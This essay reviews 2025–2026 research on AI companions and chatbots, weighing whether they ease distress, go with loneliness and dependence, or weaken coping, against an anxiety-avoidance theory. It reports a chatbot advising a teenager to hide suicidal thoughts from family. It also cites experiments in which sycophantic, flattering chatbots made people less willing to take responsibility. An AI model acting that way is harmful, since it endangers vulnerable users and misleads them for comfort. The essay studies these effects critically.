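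The interviewer had raised the death of Sophie, a young woman who confided in an AI therapist before she killed herself. Bloom thought the chatbot had responded appropriately, and the transcript does show it urging her to reach out to someone right away. (He found another case alarming, in which a chatbot reportedly advised a teenager to keep his suicidal thoughts from his family.) Sophie's mother, the writer Laura Reiley, thought the chatbot should have raised some sort of alarm, and Bloom said he didn't know what the policy should be. Reiley also worried that AI companions make it easier for people "to avoid talking to humans about the hardest things". Bloom's defence doesn't address that worry, because having a chatbot to confide in can make a person feel able to avoid talking to anyone else, even when the chatbot gives excellent advice to do so.

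That is also a problem for the design ideas above, since a suggestion to contact a friend may change nothing. An automatic alert would be more likely to reach someone, but some people confide in a chatbot because they expect it to tell no one.

Bloom's comparison also needs some care, because people who confide in a chatbot may be lonelier to begin with than people who confide in their mothers. They could therefore do worse even if the chatbot were helping. A count of disasters would miss slower losses, such as friendships people never start because their evenings are pleasant enough without them. It still makes sense to weigh harms and benefits, but studies should follow similar people over time and count what they stop doing as a harm.

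That downside may be close to zero for the 80-year-old with dementia, but it could be large for a teenager like Kabir, who dropped his friends out of anxiety. A companion that was always available and never critical might make his evenings much happier, but also make it easier for him to stay at home.

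## What studies of chatbot users show, 2025 and 2026

Three claims matter for judging chatbots by Dennis-Tiwary's theory of avoidance: that they relieve distress in the short term, that heavy use goes with loneliness or reliance, and that easy comfort weakens people's ability to cope. She makes none of these claims in the openings of her autumn 2026 newsletters. Her theory assumes the short-term relief, and it implies that easy comfort weakens coping if asking a chatbot for comfort is a way of escaping a feeling. The link between heavy use and loneliness or reliance fits her theory whether heavy use is a cause or an effect, because she thinks that anxious people look for escapes and that escaping keeps them anxious.

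Heavy use has the most research behind it, though most of these studies measured loneliness and not anxiety.

### Why heavy users might be lonelier

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which 981 adults talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Four of the eleven authors worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and the rest at the MIT Media Lab. The researchers randomly assigned participants to type or to speak with one of two ChatGPT voices, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

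By the end of the study, people who had spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier and socialized less. They also scored higher on emotional dependence, a measure of how much they felt they needed the chatbot and how upset they were without it. The regression coefficients were 0.03 for loneliness and 0.10 for dependence, both statistically significant.

The researchers assigned the topic and the voice, but people chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led to longer chats rather than resulted from them. The analysis took account of how lonely each person was at the start, which helps, but it can't account for events during the study. For example, a man whose girlfriend moves out in the second week will probably be lonelier by the fourth, and he may well talk to ChatGPT more in the meantime.

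What counted as heavy use in the trial was also fairly light. The average was 5.3 minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged 28, so the trial provides little evidence about people who spend their evenings with a companion chatbot.

For *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who had chosen their own companions on Character.AI, a platform for chatting with invented characters. They published the results in Nature Human Behaviour in August 2026. People who mainly wanted companionship reported lower well-being than others who used the chatbots as intensely. The coefficient was −0.48, and the researchers had set 0.10 as the smallest effect size of interest. The gap was wider among people who used the chatbots more intensely or were more willing to tell them private things.

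Across all users, though, more intense use went with higher well-being. This doesn't necessarily contradict the ChatGPT trial, because the two teams measured different things. Zhang and colleagues' intensity scale covers how emotionally connected people feel to their chatbots as well as how long they spend with them.

There are several reasons for caution about the companionship result:

- Three of the six well-being questions concern loneliness, social support and belonging, so people with few friends would score lower whatever chatbots did to them.
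- The coefficient shrinks to −0.22 in a model that accounts for the number of close friends and relatives instead of intensity.
- The link with private disclosure appears when people choose their main reason for using chatbots from a list, but it isn't significant when the researchers classify people's own descriptions of the relationship.
- Everyone in the sample had used the platform for over a month, so people who tried it briefly and left are missing.

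The survey also questioned people only once. Of the conversations in which people disclosed the most, 18% involved suicidal thoughts. People who tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts were probably already doing badly. The headline of Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) therefore goes further than the paper, which says it can't establish cause.

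*Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) provides more evidence that people in distress seek out chatbots. Support-seeking made up 11.3% of use among people with more symptoms of depression and 5.3% among those with fewer. The group with more symptoms also used ChatGPT more between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. Depression and phone use can both keep people awake, and the researchers say their data can't establish why people turned to ChatGPT at night.

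Following people over time can show which change came first. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. Their results depended on the measure they used. With a single question about emotional isolation, more social chatbot use predicted more loneliness later. With a broader and more stable measure of social connection, feeling disconnected predicted more chatbot use later, but chatbot use didn't significantly predict feeling disconnected. Loneliness and chatbot use could each increase the other, but in this study the evidence that chatbot use increases loneliness comes from one question. In PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness*, Folk and Dunn warn against strong conclusions because their analyses were exploratory.

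### What happens when chance decides who gets the chatbot

Randomly assigning who talks to a chatbot avoids much of this problem, because each group should then have similar numbers of lonely people and of people about to go through a breakup. A clear difference between the groups at the end probably comes from the chatbot.

Li (2025), in *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, ran a trial with 296 first-semester university students. For two weeks, each texted a randomly chosen fellow student, talked to a supportive chatbot called Sam or wrote a brief daily journal entry. Loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a student and about 2% in the other two groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The journal entry was one sentence a day, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot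 at easing loneliness* (2026), so talking to Sam helped no more than a minimal writing task.

It did no worse either, which counts against the idea that a few minutes a day with a friendly chatbot makes people lonelier. The trial also suggests that a chatbot can't replace the company Dennis-Tiwary recommends, at least for loneliness among new students. But new students are unusually good company for each other, since both need friends and might meet for coffee, while an isolated 80-year-old may have nobody to text. Sam also ran on GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model.

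A trial of Replika, a commercial companion app, had a similar result. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that 183 people chatted with a companion or played word games every day for 21 days, and that the companion had no overall effect on loneliness or on relationships with people. Four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion. This fits a review of 12 studies that found meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots but not enough evidence to call them true attachment or a distinct addiction, as Dolan (2026) describes in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached*.

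However, according to *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), the researchers asked participants not to tell Replika anything sensitive, for security reasons. The trial therefore tested a companion without much of the confiding that worries people.

The ChatGPT trial assigned some people to talk about themselves. Compared with people who could discuss anything, they ended up slightly lonelier but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. These results adjust for time spent, which also differed between the groups, so they don't isolate the effect of the assigned topic. If personal conversation were enough to create reliance, this group should have become more dependent. But the daily prompts were requests for things like help reflecting on what they were grateful for, which is very different from asking at midnight whether you will be fired.

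Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, looked at a different outcome from the same trial. At the start and end, participants said whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. After a month of personal conversations, preference for humans had fallen by 10.3% and preference for AI had risen by 11.6%. Among those who could discuss anything, preference for humans fell by 5.4% and preference for AI rose by 9.5%. Preferences hardly changed among those who stuck to impersonal topics.

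Participants were assigned topics at random, so the conversations themselves probably caused this shift. The trial is some of the best evidence that ordinary use can move people towards relying on a chatbot for support. But participants may simply have learned that ChatGPT was better at giving support than they expected, and the trial didn't measure whether anyone with a real problem then called a friend less often.

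### Short-term relief and supervised therapy

The least disputed of the three claims is that chatbots can make people feel better for a while. Li notes that earlier research found immediate benefits from brief conversations, and many of Zhang and colleagues' participants described better moods and less loneliness. In *Tool or Companion*, Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira (2026) also accept some evidence of short-term benefit, but they list reports of emotional dependence, worsening symptoms and self-harm.

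The most impressive improvement comes from Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy. Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, tested it on 210 adults with depression, generalized anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. Some used it for four weeks, and the others went on a waiting list. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports that users' symptoms fell by an average of 51% for depression and 31% for anxiety, and their concerns related to eating disorders fell by 19%.

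*Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (Psychiatric News, 2025) confirms that Therabot's users improved more than people on a waiting list. But the percentages describe how much the users changed, not the difference between the two groups, and some of the people waiting would have improved anyway. People on a waiting list also know that they aren't getting treatment yet. Unlike the 2025 trial of Dennis-Tiwary's game, this one had no sham version, so it can't show how much of Therabot's effect came from expecting help or from having something to talk to every day.

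Therabot's developers based its training on established psychotherapy practice, including cognitive behavioural therapy, which Dennis-Tiwary recommends. Her theory is compatible with a chatbot that gets anxious people to face what they fear, but a lower anxiety score doesn't show that Therabot did this.

These results don't carry over to Replika or Character.AI. Heinz and colleagues point out that nobody has trained or evaluated existing companions for treating clinical symptoms. The Therabot researchers also warn that generative AI can be dangerous to someone in a crisis if no clinician is overseeing it. In Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), Nicholas Jacobson, one of the researchers, says that nothing replaces in-person care, but that the United States has an average of 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety alone for every available provider.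 The realistic alternative to a therapy chatbot is therefore often no therapy, so comparing chatbot users with people on a waiting list is fairer than it first appears.

The distinction between companions and general assistants is much less clear. Shi and colleagues argue that people usually come to use chatbots for emotional support without planning to. For example, someone asks for help with a tense email, complains about the colleague it is addressed to and gets a kind reply. They cite a survey in which about a quarter of American users had turned to AI for emotional support. Labels are unreliable on companion platforms too. Only 12% of Zhang and colleagues' participants gave companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51% described their favourite one in words like "friend" or "partner".

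A ChatGPT user who asks for comfort every night may therefore have more in common with a Replika user than with someone who uses ChatGPT to write code. Shi and colleagues want regulation to cover general assistants and would limit how much a chatbot remembers between emotional conversations, because memory speeds up attachment. This limit conflicts with the design that Dennis-Tiwary's theory suggests, which relies on memory to spot a recurring worry.

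### Does easy comfort weaken coping?

This is the claim closest to Dennis-Tiwary's theory, and the evidence for it is thin.

In the ChatGPT trial, people who tended to avoid their own emotions at the start were more likely to be lonelier at the end, with a coefficient of 0.07. Dennis-Tiwary would probably not be surprised. But the analysis was exploratory and treated avoidance as a trait that people brought with them, so it doesn't show whether ChatGPT made anyone more avoidant. It also doesn't show whether ChatGPT contributed to the loneliness, because the trial had no group that didn't use a chatbot, and avoidant people may have become lonelier over the month anyway.

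Three experiments with more than 2,400 participants, which Stanford researchers published in Science in March 2026, provide better evidence that a chatbot can discourage people from dealing with a problem. The Next Web (2026) reports that a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot, meaning one that flatters and agrees too readily, made people less willing to take responsibility. This looks a lot like relief replacing action, since people who hear that they were right have less reason to apologize. But the experiments concern flattery, and a chatbot can comfort someone without telling them that they were right. One conversation also can't show whether a habit of seeking comfort weakens a person's ability to do without it.

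The evidence on habits is mostly individual accounts. Armstrong (2026), in *Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult*, describes a woman in her mid-20s with generalized anxiety disorder and depression who had done well socially, at school and at work. She came to use ChatGPT to write emails, interpret social interactions, make decisions and predict the future, and grew increasingly uncomfortable doing these things by herself. Her case very closely matches Dennis-Tiwary's account of avoidance. But she is only one patient, and her anxiety or depression might have worn down her confidence even without ChatGPT.

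*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), which examines AI support among people with suicidal thoughts and other mental health concerns, includes a first-person statement about returning to a chatbot for reassurance "even when I've told myself to stop". Another statement describes using AI to work out how to start a difficult conversation, which is productive anxiety if the conversation then takes place. A survey that measured only hours of use would not distinguish between these two people.

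Clinicians who treat obsessive-compulsive disorder often see patients seek reassurance compulsively. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* argues that chatbots, being fast, patient and agreeable, fit easily into the familiar cycle in which reassurance brings relief but strengthens obsessions. The paper suggests that clinicians ask patients about their AI use, have them monitor it and train them to tolerate distress, but adds that nobody has evaluated these remedies. The reasoning is sound for people with the disorder, but it's unclear how far it extends to someone who wants reassurance during a bad week.

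As of December 2026, no published trial seems to have measured whether chatbots change how much people avoid, how well they tolerate distress or how often they seek reassurance, so this part of the argument is untested. Testing it wouldn't be very difficult. Researchers could randomly give anxious job seekers a chatbot that soothes them, one that helps them prepare or none, count how many interviews each group attended over two months, then take the chatbots away for a week and see how people coped. Dennis-Tiwary's theory predicts that the soothed group would feel better on the first night but cancel more interviews by the end. If they attended as many interviews as the other groups and coped as well during the week without chatbots, that would be strong evidence against applying her theory to chatbots.
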